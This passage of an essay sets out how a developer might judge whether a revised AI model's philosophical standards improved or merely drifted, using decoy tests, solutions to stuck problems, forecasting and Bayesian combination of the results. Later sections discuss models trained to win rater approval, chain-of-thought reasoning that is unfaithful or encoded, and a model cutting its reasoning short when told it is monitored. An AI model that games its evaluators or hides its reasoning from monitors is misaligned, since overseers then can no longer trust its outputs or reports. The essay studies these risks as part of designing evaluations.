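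Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%, though they don't claim that predictability is the cause. Version A may therefore favour version B's defence of the new guidelines partly because it reads like something version A would write. Having a model from another family paraphrase the defence should weaken this effect.

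The order of the answers made an even bigger difference. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers in a comparison, the judges picked a different winner 55.4% of the time. If version A is choosing between the old and new guidelines, the developer should run each comparison in both orders and count only the choices that stay the same.

### The decoy test

The developer can measure how easily version A approves bad changes instead of correcting for each of these biases separately. The developer writes a deliberately bad revision as a decoy, such as a rule to prefer whichever conclusion takes fewer words to state. Someone argues equally hard for the decoy and the real revision, and separate copies of version A judge each one. The table gives invented results.

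| What version A sees | Approves real revision | Approves decoy | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in improvement, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule and changed answers only | 40% | 20% | 2.00 | 67% |
| The same, plus the argument for the change | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 53% |

After the argument, an approval has a likelihood ratio of only 0.80/0.70, or 1.14, although an 80% approval rate would look like strong support without the decoy. The argument doubled approval of the real revision but raised approval of the decoy even more, so approval became much weaker evidence. A rejection after the argument would be slightly stronger evidence than an approval, since its ratio is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, which lowers the developer's confidence from 50% to 40%.

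The calculation assumes that version A approves of genuine improvements as often as it approved of this revision. The developer can check this with changes that almost everyone agrees are good, such as a new rule to use base rates when interpreting medical tests. The developer also needs more than one decoy, because version A may happen to dislike the first. A good second decoy is the opposite of the real revision, giving intuition even more weight than version A does. If version A approves of both this decoy and the real revision, it is responding to the arguments and has no settled view about the direction of change.

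Equal effort on both cases is hard to arrange. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. If version B writes both cases, the ten-point gap in the table could arise just because version B already agrees with one of them. A model that favors neither revision should write both, at the same length and with the same number of claims. The developer also needs about 290 runs for each revision to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 70%.

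### When each generation grades the next

In the plan that Bentham's Bulldog calls the escalating ladder, human philosophers grade the first AI, each AI then grades its successor, and developers modify each generation to improve its grades. The plan therefore relies on approval by earlier versions over many generations. The argument for it is that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. It is easier to see that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last century, was doing very good work than to do work as good. If every generation can judge work that is slightly better than its own, successive AIs can progress well beyond human ability.

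The graders are supposed to reward an AI for reasoning well and stay as neutral as possible between theories, though a wild enough conclusion would still count against it. This is a sensible answer to the worry that a grader would reject a successor just for disagreeing with it. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ability to recognise good philosophy might at some level stop exceeding the ability to do it, but thinks it would be a bit surprising if the pattern suddenly broke down.

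People can recognise work better than their own, but Parfit is a favourable example. His readers had decades of published criticism to help them, and they shared most of his standards. A grader on the ladder has to judge a successor whose standards may differ from its own, which makes it hard to tell competence from agreement. When version B dismisses the intuition about promises to the dead, whether a grader sees carelessness or rigour will depend on whether it trusts such intuitions, and no neutral account of philosophical skill settles which judgement is right.

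Training makes this worse. Developers would grade each generation and then modify it to get better grades, which rewards whatever impresses the grader. The small Google model became more consistent but no more accurate about fables when it was trained on its own judgements. If the graders overrate long answers full of claims, ten rounds of training will probably produce very long ones.

Errors also persist because later graders judge by the standards they inherited. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on its standards without harmful drift, the chance that ten generations in a row do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

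The plan would be safer if developers ran a decoy test at every generation, with decoys written by people or models outside the ladder. They should also keep the early versions and the human philosophers as graders for any later work they can still follow. Once a generation approves decoys nearly as often as real candidates, its grades carry almost no information, and developers should stop there.

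## Solving stuck problems: real solutions and apparent ones

Approval from version A may only show that someone argued well for the change. A solution to a problem that version A kept failing to solve is better evidence, because people can examine it without asking either version what it thinks. Version B also had no say in which problems version A was already stuck on. If version B drew up its own list, it would tend to pick untidy theories that simpler principles could replace.

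Suppose using an improved standard gives a 10% chance of solving a given stuck problem, and using a drifted one gives a 1% chance of solving it by luck. A solution then favors improvement over drift by a likelihood ratio of 10. A failure has a ratio of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so it is only weak evidence of drift. When a standard is tested against accepted past verdicts, by contrast, failures matter most.

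These figures assume that people can recognise a solution. If a standard that fails to solve the problem still has a 30% chance of producing something that passes for a solution, an improved standard would seem to succeed 37% of the time and a drifted one 31%, so the ratio falls to 1.2. Checks that cut the 30% to 2% would raise the ratio to about 4. The main task in using this marker is therefore to catch solutions that are only apparent.

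### MacIntyre's three conditions

Taylor developed his argument about transitions from an idea of Alasdair MacIntyre's. MacIntyre studied traditions of enquiry, which are communities that have built up their own standards for judging arguments. He says a tradition is in an epistemological crisis when it keeps failing by its own standards. According to Lutz's *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (2019), MacIntyre holds that to end the crisis, the tradition must solve the problems that caused it, explain why its earlier account was open to that kind of failure, and show how both fit into its longer history.

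Mercury's orbit shows why solving the problem is not enough. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts over time, and astronomers could not explain about 43 seconds of arc per century of that shift. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016, not 2. If the power is 2 + *δ*, the closest point moves about an extra 180*δ* degrees per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is 180 × 0.00000016 × 415 = 0.012 degrees, which is 43 seconds of arc.

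Hall's rule gets the right answer and keeps almost everything in Newton's theory. But that power was chosen only because it gives the right answer, so the rule doesn't explain why Newton's theory failed. It also implied a shift in the Moon's orbit, which better calculations ruled out within about ten years. Einstein's general relativity gives the 43 seconds without a number chosen to fit. It also explains why the problem appeared with Mercury, since Newton's law is a close approximation where gravity is weak, and Mercury is nearest the Sun, where gravity is stronger. General relativity keeps what Newton's theory got right because the approximation is so good elsewhere.

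The demand for a solution rules out accounts that only explain the failure, such as the view that human minds are too limited to understand consciousness. The demand for an explanation rules out patches like Hall's. The demand for continuity rules out changing the subject, as astronomers would if they avoided the problem of Mercury by no longer studying planets. MacIntyre makes one exception to continuity. If a rival tradition explains people's failure better than they can, and they can see this by their own standards, they should admit that the rival is superior.

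Even a tradition that meets all three conditions may fail later. Trenery (2014), in *Alasdair MacIntyre, George Lindbeck and the Nature of Tradition*, reads MacIntyre's test as retrospective. On this reading, the test can show that a system of belief is unjustified, but can justify one only provisionally. According to Lutz, MacIntyre complained that philosophers tend to behave like Jane Austen's Emma, who discovers she was wrong and promptly becomes certain of something else.

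### Counting gains and losses

Larry Laudan, who also tested methods against past episodes, measured progress by problem-solving in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). In his account, a theory gains credit for the number and importance of the observed facts it explains, and loses credit for the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it creates. This measure is attractive where there is no fixed standard, because people can apply it without knowing whether the theory is true.

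Laudan counts something as a problem if people at the time believed it needed explaining. Medieval scholars believed hot goat's blood could split diamonds. The philosopher Alexander Bird objects that Laudan would have to count a theory of how it does so as progress, even though it can't. Similarly, an ingenious theory of how the dead can be wronged would count as progress even if the dead can't be wronged.

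A new theory can also fail to explain something that the old one explained, which philosophers call Kuhn loss after Thomas Kuhn. Descartes thought that a whirling fluid carries the planets round the Sun, which explained why they all travel in the same direction. Newton's gravity allows orbits in either direction, so physics had no explanation for the shared direction until astronomers worked out how planets could form from a rotating cloud.

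Because of such losses, whether a revision is a net gain depends on how much each problem counts. Suppose version B solves five of version A's stuck problems but can no longer explain three things that version A could, such as why it is wrong to neglect a grave that nobody visits. If every problem counts equally, version B is two ahead. If version A rates each lost answer as twice as important as each solved problem, version B is one behind. The developer should have version A rate its problems and its existing answers before the revision. If version B comes out ahead only when it sets the weights itself, the gain is weak evidence of improvement. Losing an explanation shouldn't count against version B if the thing explained doesn't happen, such as goat's blood splitting diamonds.

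### The verification principle

The best-known attempt to clear away philosophical problems with a new standard came from the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the 1920s and 1930s. Their verification principle held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true or false by definition, or if some possible observation would count for or against it. A. J. Ayer brought the principle to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). As an example of a statement that fails the test, he gave F. H. Bradley's remark that the Absolute, Bradley's name for reality as a whole, enters into evolution and progress but is itself incapable of them.

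The principle seemed to do well by MacIntyre's conditions. It disposed of problems that metaphysicians had argued about for centuries, and it explained why they had made no progress, since no observation could have settled their disputes. Its supporters could also claim continuity with Einstein, who had shown that the question of whether two distant events are simultaneous has no answer until someone specifies a frame of reference.

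But they could not state the principle in a way that worked. If a statement is meaningful only when observations could prove it conclusively, then "all copper expands when heated" is meaningless, because nobody can test every piece of copper. Ayer therefore proposed a weaker version, in which a statement is meaningful if, together with other premises, it implies an observation that those premises alone do not imply.

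Isaiah Berlin pointed out that this criterion admits every statement. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" passes because, together with the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white", it implies that this is white, which the premise alone does not. Ayer restricted the extra premises in 1946, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that, given any three independent observation statements, every statement or its negation passes the new version too.

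The principle also fails its own test, because it isn't true by definition and no observation could bear on it. Defenders replied that it was a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful". But a metaphysician can reject a proposal, and then the old problems return. Accepting the principle also meant large losses. Ayer had to treat "stealing is wrong" as an expression of feeling that is neither true nor false, which makes it hard to explain how people reason from one moral claim to another. He later told an interviewer that the movement's main defect was that nearly all of it was false.

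Dissolving a problem can still be a real advance. Einstein's theory specifies which questions about time no longer arise and which remain. For example, we can still ask which of two events came first if one could have caused the other, because all observers agree on their order. The verificationists never managed to separate questions this way, because each version of their principle either ruled out physics or allowed claims about the Absolute. They could have discovered this sooner by testing each version on ordinary scientific laws and obvious nonsense before applying it to metaphysics.

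### Apparent solutions and how to catch them

Version A gives contradictory answers about whether anyone can wrong the dead, and this contradiction can serve as a test problem. Version B might seem to resolve it in several ways without really doing so.

| What version B does | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Redefines the problem | It shows that broken promises harm the living | Fix the wording, and what any answer must explain, before the revision |
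| Declares it meaningless | It says that "wronging the dead" has no meaning | Apply the same test of meaning to questions everyone understands, such as whether we can wrong someone who never finds out |
| Lowers the bar | It accepts an answer because it has few exceptions | Mark old failed attempts by the new bar and see whether they now pass |
| Finds an existing answer | It repeats a published argument that the victim is the person as she was while alive | Search the literature, and give version A the same library |
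| Moves the difficulty | It says that past people still exist, so we can wrong them | List the new assumptions and look for the old problem in each |

In the last example, the problem returns as the question of how breaking a promise today could affect someone who exists only in the past. The published argument in the row above may well be right, and if so, the problem has a solution. But version B deserves no credit for the solution if version A would have accepted the same argument after reading the same paper.

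Redefinition is harder to judge. Galileo replaced the question of what keeps a cannonball moving with the question of what changes its motion, and physics benefited. If people who cared about the old question agree that the new one covers what they wanted to know, the replacement is probably legitimate. If only supporters of the new standard think so, the original problem is still unsolved.

### AI on open mathematical problems

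These checks are easiest to try in mathematics, because its problems have exact statements and computers can verify proofs. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language in which each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues these problems on a website, objected that "open" on the site meant only that he personally knew of no solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

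AI systems have since produced solutions too. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about a question Erdős posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Bloom called those results "big news" and ranked them above the one from May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), though none had been peer reviewed.

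An unsolved problem isn't necessarily stuck. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that many Erdős problems attracted little attention and proved easy once somebody tried. For its new benchmark, Epoch AI had Bloom choose 68 problems he considered difficult and significant from the 652 still unsolved in August 2026.

The benchmark's rules block most of the evasions in the table. Each problem has a fixed statement in Lean, and a program accepts a submission only if it proves or disproves exactly that statement from a permitted set of axioms. A model therefore can't redefine the problem, dismiss it, accept a weaker proof or hide the difficulty in a new assumption. None of the problems had a known solution when Epoch AI chose them, and the models worked offline with a library of papers from 2022 or earlier.

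Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Further attempts, many with bigger budgets, brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three. A developer who gave versions A and B one attempt each could therefore mistake luck for a difference in ability.

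By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release. The solutions will eventually enter the training data of later models, so those models will have to be compared on the remaining problems.

OpenAI published that release, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 6 October. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's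 *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, hypotheses and citations.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. That leaves roughly 400 manuscripts whose main result no computer has checked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the release to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. The number of withdrawals so far is a poor guide to how many proofs have errors, because reading hundreds of papers carefully takes a long time.

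Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The written proof may also differ from the one that Lean checked, as happened with OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

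On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Outsiders can't apply any of the checks above because the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considers it. Until the proof is public, the claim is little evidence of anything.

Some of the October results may also be weaker evidence than solutions to stuck problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suspect the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. A valid proof is valid whoever chose the question, but a model that picks its own questions may pick ones that suit its abilities. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without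 them, nobody can compare its success rate with another model's.

Even the proofs that hold up show mainly that AI models now meet mathematicians' existing standard of proof more often, which doesn't show that a change of standard was an improvement. The disputed change is accepting proofs that a computer has checked but nobody understands. More than twenty winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration expressing concern about solutions detached from human understanding, and Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, counts over 8,000 further supporters. One mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

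Lean can establish that a theorem is true without anybody learning why earlier attempts failed. That is enough for someone who only wants to use the theorem, but it doesn't meet MacIntyre's demand for an explanation.

### What philosophy lacks

Philosophers have no proof checker like Lean for most of their questions, so people have to judge the answers. An experiment in AI research, which has some of the same difficulty, suggests how they might do it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' own authors graded the answers and rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

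This method, which Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluation, guards against two of the evasions well. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have found the answers in the literature. The people who asked the question are also well placed to notice when an answer addresses a different question. But two papers are a small sample, and authors, like the graders on the escalating ladder, may mistake agreement with their own standards for quality.

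Specialists do not yet appear to have accepted any AI solution to an open philosophical problem. In the closest case, an automated theorem prover found that the axioms in Kurt Gödel's 1970 notes for a proof of God's existence contradict each other. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo described the discovery in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016). A version by the logician Dana Scott, which changes one definition, avoids the contradiction. Anyone can check the inconsistency result, but it leaves open whether God exists.

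Much of philosophy is like this. A computer could confirm version A's contradiction about the dead but not resolve it. The lack of an accepted AI solution is also only weak evidence that AI systems reason badly about philosophy, because human philosophers rarely produce one either. The results that nearly all philosophers accept are mostly refutations, such as the finding that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge.

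A developer could still run a shadow evaluation in philosophy. Philosophers with unpublished papers on stuck problems would write down beforehand what any acceptable answer has to explain. Versions A and B would each attempt the problems several times. The philosophers, along with critics who hold opposing views, would grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. As in the decoy test, the developer should mix in bad answers, such as ones that redefine the problem or hide the difficulty in a new assumption. If only graders who already preferred simplicity accept version B's answers, their acceptance is weak evidence that B reasons better.

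## Putting the markers together: a worked assessment

Suppose the developer has now run all five kinds of test on version B, and every result favours it. Version B did slightly worse than version A on the 20 sealed verdicts, so suppose also that the developer has since collected 150 new ones. The likelihood ratios in the table are illustrative.

| Marker | What the developer found | Ratio | How training for approval could produce the same result |
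|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive success | Better forecasts, with leakage controlled | 1.5 | It mostly couldn't |
| Convergence | Other companies' models also moved towards simplicity | 1.2 | Their raters like tidy arguments too |
| Accepted past verdicts | A small lead on the new sealed cases | 1.3 | Raters mark down answers that contradict settled verdicts |
| Endorsement | Version A approves the revision more often than a decoy | 2 | Version A learned its tastes from similar raters |
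| Stuck problems | Graders accept its answer about promises to the dead | 2 | The answer reads like a solution |

Multiplying the five ratios gives about 9.4, which would take someone from even odds to 90% confidence that version B is an improvement. But multiplying is only correct if the markers are independent, both among improved standards and among drifted ones. They aren't, as the last column shows, because training a system to produce philosophy that people approve of can raise the last four markers at once.

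Multiplying the markers' ratios can overstate the evidence when the markers share a cause. Suppose four markers each appear in 75% of genuine improvements and 50% of drifted changes. Each has a ratio of 1.5, and the four ratios multiply to about 5. Now suppose that half the drifted changes come from training for approval, which produces each marker 80% of the time, and half are random, producing each marker 20% of the time. All four then appear together in (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴)/2, or about 21%, of drifted changes, compared with 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of improvements. The four markers together therefore have a ratio of about 1.5, the same as one alone.

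The first favourable result provides nearly all the evidence for improvement. It also raises the chance that any drift came from training for approval, and a model trained that way would probably produce the other three markers anyway. On these figures, the third and fourth favourable results count slightly against improvement, since training for approval produces them a little more often than improvement does.

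Dependence can also raise the joint ratio. If real philosophical skill tends to produce all four markers together, they will coincide in more than 32% of improvements. Nobody has measured either rate for philosophy. A cautious developer can count the last four markers in the table as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 2, the largest of the four. The total is then 1.5 × 2 = 3.

The same correction applies to Bentham's Bulldog's advice to trust what AI philosophers agree on when they were developed by different methods. If people choose which systems to keep partly by whether they like the answers, their taste affects which systems survive from every method.

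### How much the starting odds matter

The table shows how confident the developer should be in version B, depending on how likely an improvement seemed before any results came in.

| Confidence before the tests | All five multiplied (9.4) | Last four counted as 2 (total 3) | Last four ignored (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 25% | 14% |
| 25% | 76% | 50% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| 75% | 97% | 90% | 82% |

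Ideally the starting figure would come from a record of how often earlier revisions of this kind turned out well, but nobody has such a record for philosophy. The developer can still write down a figure and the reasons for it before running the tests. Version A contradicted itself about the dead, so it had room to improve. But the model wrote the new guidelines itself and may have picked principles that are easy to defend. Suppose the developer starts at 50% and a sceptical colleague at 25%.

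They end at 75% and 50%. If they had multiplied all five ratios, they would have ended at 90% and 76%, and both might have felt safe adopting version B. Counting the same evidence several times makes their disagreement about the starting odds look less important than it is.

The developer therefore concludes that there is a 75% chance that version B is an improvement. The colleague puts the chance at 50%. Both estimates are reasonable given these results.

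### The test that would change most

The biggest uncertainty in this calculation is whether to give the last four markers a ratio of 1, 2 or 6. The developer can reduce it by training 20 copies of version A solely to please raters, then counting how many show all four markers.

Suppose that 30% of genuine improvements show all four, that approval accounts for half of the plausible drift, and that the rest of the drift shows all four 5% of the time. If 5 of the 20 copies show all four, the rate for drift as a whole is (25% + 5%)/2 = 15%, and the joint ratio is 30%/15% = 2, as the developer assumed. If only one copy shows all four, the ratio is 6, the total is 9, and the developer's confidence rises from 75% to 90%. If 11 copies show all four, the ratio is 1 and confidence falls to 60%.

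Suppose, by comparison, that the developer ran a second round of forecasting, which 60% of improved standards and 40% of drifted ones would pass. A pass would raise the developer's confidence to 82% and a failure would lower it to 67%. Even these shifts overstate what the developer would learn, because the main doubt about forecasting is whether success at it carries over to ethics, and another round wouldn't address that.

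Twenty copies allow only a rough estimate. If 5 show all four markers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The test also covers only one common cause. Something else, such as a textbook that the graders and all the models have read, could affect several markers and explain Version B's results.

### When the markers disagree

Results this uniformly favourable would be unusual. Suppose instead that version B forecasts better, with a ratio of 1.5, but version A rejects the revision even after hearing the reasons, with a ratio of 0.67. The two ratios multiply to 1, which leaves the developer's odds unchanged, but the combination is still some evidence about what kind of change took place.

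Version A may have been unable to follow the argument, like the doctor who had never learned about base rates. Or version B may have become better at judging facts while its moral answers changed in ways version A rejects. To tell which happened, the developer can sort version A's objections by subject and check its score on the test with planted errors. If version A scored well and rejects only the moral answers, the developer could use version B for forecasting and keep version A for ethics.

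The rejection matters less if the aim is to find moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, since version A may be mistaken about those truths.

The opposite pattern is more worrying. If other models, past verdicts, version A and the graders all favour version B, but its forecasts are no better than version A's, the results match what one would expect from training for approval. With a ratio of 0.67 for the failed forecasting test, the total falls from 3 to about 1.3, and the developer's confidence falls to 57%.

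Version B might also solve stuck problems while losing accepted verdicts, as the verificationists did with "stealing is wrong". A standard can solve many problems if it can discard whatever makes them hard, so the developer should check whether the lost verdicts are the ones that created the problem, and whether version B gives a reason for rejecting them other than that they blocked the solution.

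A failure to converge with other companies' models is the least troubling conflict, because careful reasoners with good methods can still reach different conclusions.

### Training on the markers

So far the developer has only measured the markers and hasn't trained models on them. If someone trains a model to score well on one of them, the model will score well even if its standards have merely drifted, and that marker will no longer distinguish drift from improvement.

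Choosing among finished models has the same effect without any training. Suppose an improved standard passes some test 60% of the time and a drifted one passes 30% of the time. The ratio of these pass rates is 2. Now suppose the developer drafts ten revisions and keeps one that passes. If all ten are drifted and their results are independent, at least one will still pass 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If all ten are improved, at least one is practically certain to pass, so the ratio falls to about 1.03.

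One commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* treats philosophy as one case of a general problem with training on human approval, which rewards output that looks good whether or not it is. Wei Dai, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, says that human evaluations don't seem safe when a system with superhuman abilities is optimising for them. A grader who can spot ordinary flattery may miss an argument the system has tailored to that particular grader.

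Training on accepted verdicts has a further drawback. On the podcast of the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog discussed how selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. A reward for matching the accepted verdicts of 1700 would have trained a model not to oppose slavery. Such a reward would penalise explained reversals as well as plain losses.

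Developers still need training material. Carlsmith recommends high-quality examples of human philosophy, especially of people extending a principle to a new case they actually face, which academic papers seldom contain. He also suggests training related skills such as mathematics and calibrated forecasting. Both suggestions are sensible. Developers should keep the sealed verdicts, the decoys and version A's approval out of training, and should not look at the results on them until after choosing which version to test.

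Forecasting is a more reliable marker than the others because a model can't influence next year's court rulings by writing what a rater likes. The model can still learn tricks, such as capping its probabilities.

Some developers already report which tests they kept separate. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on that model, to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. OpenAI also cautions in the revision that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A new test is only slightly better than an old one if it closely resembles the training material.

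### Looking at how the model reasons

All five markers concern what a model produces or how others respond to it. Carlsmith proposes two further sources of evidence. One is experiments on how models reflect. Researchers would let safely contained models work towards a reflective equilibrium about their ethical views, and perhaps even modify themselves.

For version B, the developer could have 60 fresh copies of version A revise their guidelines. It would tell 30 of them that human raters will grade the result, and the other 30 that a program will check it only for contradictions. If 25 copies in the first group and 10 in the second move towards simplicity, expecting human graders explains much of the move. If 25 in each group do, that expectation doesn't explain much of it, although the copies may have learned to favour simplicity from raters in earlier training.

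Such experiments are easy to repeat, and they can reveal causes that no single revision would. But they show how a model reflects, not how well. If researchers find that models reliably reach the same view by reflecting, they still have to ask whether that view is a good one.

His other proposal is to examine the reasoning process as well as the answer. Version B might deny that a broken promise wrongs the dead because it has worked out that the feeling that it does comes from harm to the living, or because "no" is easier to defend. Only the first explanation would be a reason to trust version B on the next question. The easiest process to examine is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

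*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways chain-of-thought text can fail as a record of the model's reasoning. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need to write the text to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. Detecting all three requires a different test for each.

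The developer could run all three on version B. It could look for justifications written afterwards by adding a hint to each question, such as a remark that most raters preferred "no", and checking whether the hint appears in the reasoning. If the hint changes 20 answers but appears in the reasoning for only 5 of them, the reasoning leaves out the real cause in the other 15. Replacing a written step with a false one and checking whether the answer changes would test whether the steps matter. Paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the model can still use it would test for hidden content.

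Earlier experiments offer only limited reassurance. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that found reasoning models more faithful than other models, meaning their text better reflected what drove their answers, but that work tested only one kind of hint. The paper also cites a finding that models can appear faithful while leaving out key factors.

The newest models' reasoning may be harder to read. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though still legible. Anthropic's reports show some unfaithful reasoning throughout, but faithfulness tends to improve in more powerful models. None of the three companies publishes a full set of tests for faithfulness.

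Models may also write differently when they are told their reasoning is monitored. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding that telling Astra about a monitor can make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of hidden coded reasoning. That is somewhat reassuring for anyone reading version B's reasoning, but a strong model could probably give a yes-or-no verdict about the dead without writing anything first.

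A record can be useful for one purpose but not another. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-weight reasoning models. On questions about security flaws, it found evidence that internal representations influenced the models' behaviour, yet a monitor given the reference answer did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. On factual questions with a hint from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

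Written reasoning is therefore better at exposing drift than at ruling it out. Suppose a model that has drifted towards approval mentions what raters like in its reasoning for 30% of answers, and an improved model does so for 3%. Finding such a remark in one randomly chosen answer gives a ratio of 0.03/0.30, or 0.1, which is strong evidence of drift. Finding none gives 0.97/0.70, or about 1.4, which is only weak evidence of improvement. The test works only while nobody trains the model against such remarks. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the reasoning encourages a model to hide it without changing the behaviour behind it. A drifted model trained this way might stop mentioning raters but still seek their approval.

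### False confidence

Wei Dai worries that partial progress of this kind could make things worse. His post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers can see are unsolved from those they overlook or don't understand. Solving the visible problems removes a reason to delay, so companies deploy powerful AI sooner and leave less time to solve the rest. Good scores on five markers could also lead to earlier deployment by reassuring people about AI philosophy, even though faults the markers can't detect may remain.

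Whether this is right depends on what people would do without the tests. Suppose 40% of revised models have a fault that the markers detect, and 30%, independently, have one that the markers miss. If nobody would use an untested model, testing raises the share of all models that are in use with a hidden fault from zero to 18%, because 60% pass and 30% of those have a fault the markers miss. If people would have used every model anyway, testing cuts the share in use with any fault from 58% to 18%.

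Commenters under Dai's post doubt that visible problems deter anyone. One points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot, Grok. People are also less wary of AI philosophy than they used to be. *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (Kaufman, 2026) describes a year of social media discussion about academic philosophers who have embraced AI in their research. The more people already rely on AI philosophy, the stronger the case for testing it, provided the developer reports a result like 75% as 75%, not as a pass.

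Another objection is that people would notice if an AI were bad at philosophy and wouldn't give it power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that got its sums wrong. But mathematicians can check sums. In response to a related comparison with economic policies that look good but aren't, Dai says people can probably recover from such policies. He is more afraid of a future in which people could permanently lock in their present values.

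Bentham's Bulldog argues for a lower standard, because even if AIs miss the right answers to moral questions, they will probably come closer than humans do. He ranks current models' answers below those of doctoral students and above those of most undergraduates, and would be surprised if AIs could never surpass the best human philosophers. Dai's own comment under Carlsmith's essay supports this argument, since he says much of human philosophy must be wrong given how much people disagree. People who reject AI advice as unreliable will usually end up relying on human advice, which is also unreliable.

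That is a fair standard for someone choosing between a human adviser and an AI. It doesn't help a developer choose between versions A and B, and someone still has to use the same imperfect markers to establish that the AI is better than the human. When many people use the same model, they are also exposed to the same errors. If 1,000 officials each consult a different adviser who is right 60% of the time, about 400 get bad advice, but they can see from their disagreement that the question is hard. If they all consult one model that is right 70% of the time, the average falls to 300, but on any one question either all of them get bad advice or none do, so they have no disagreement to alert them to a hard question.

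### Acting on a weak verdict

Carlsmith observes that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and carry on. The worst mistakes are those that set people permanently on the wrong path. So 75% confidence can justify some uses of version B and not others. If an improved standard would bring a benefit of 1 in some use and a drifted one would do harm *h*, adopting version B does more good than harm on average when 0.75 × 1 > 0.25 × *h*, which means *h* must be less than 3. For the sceptical colleague, who is 50% confident, *h* must be less than 1.

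Suggesting objections to a philosopher's draft passes easily, because a bad objection wastes only a few minutes. Deciding who may settle other planets, which is close to one of Carlsmith's examples, fails by a wide margin because the decision may be irreversible.

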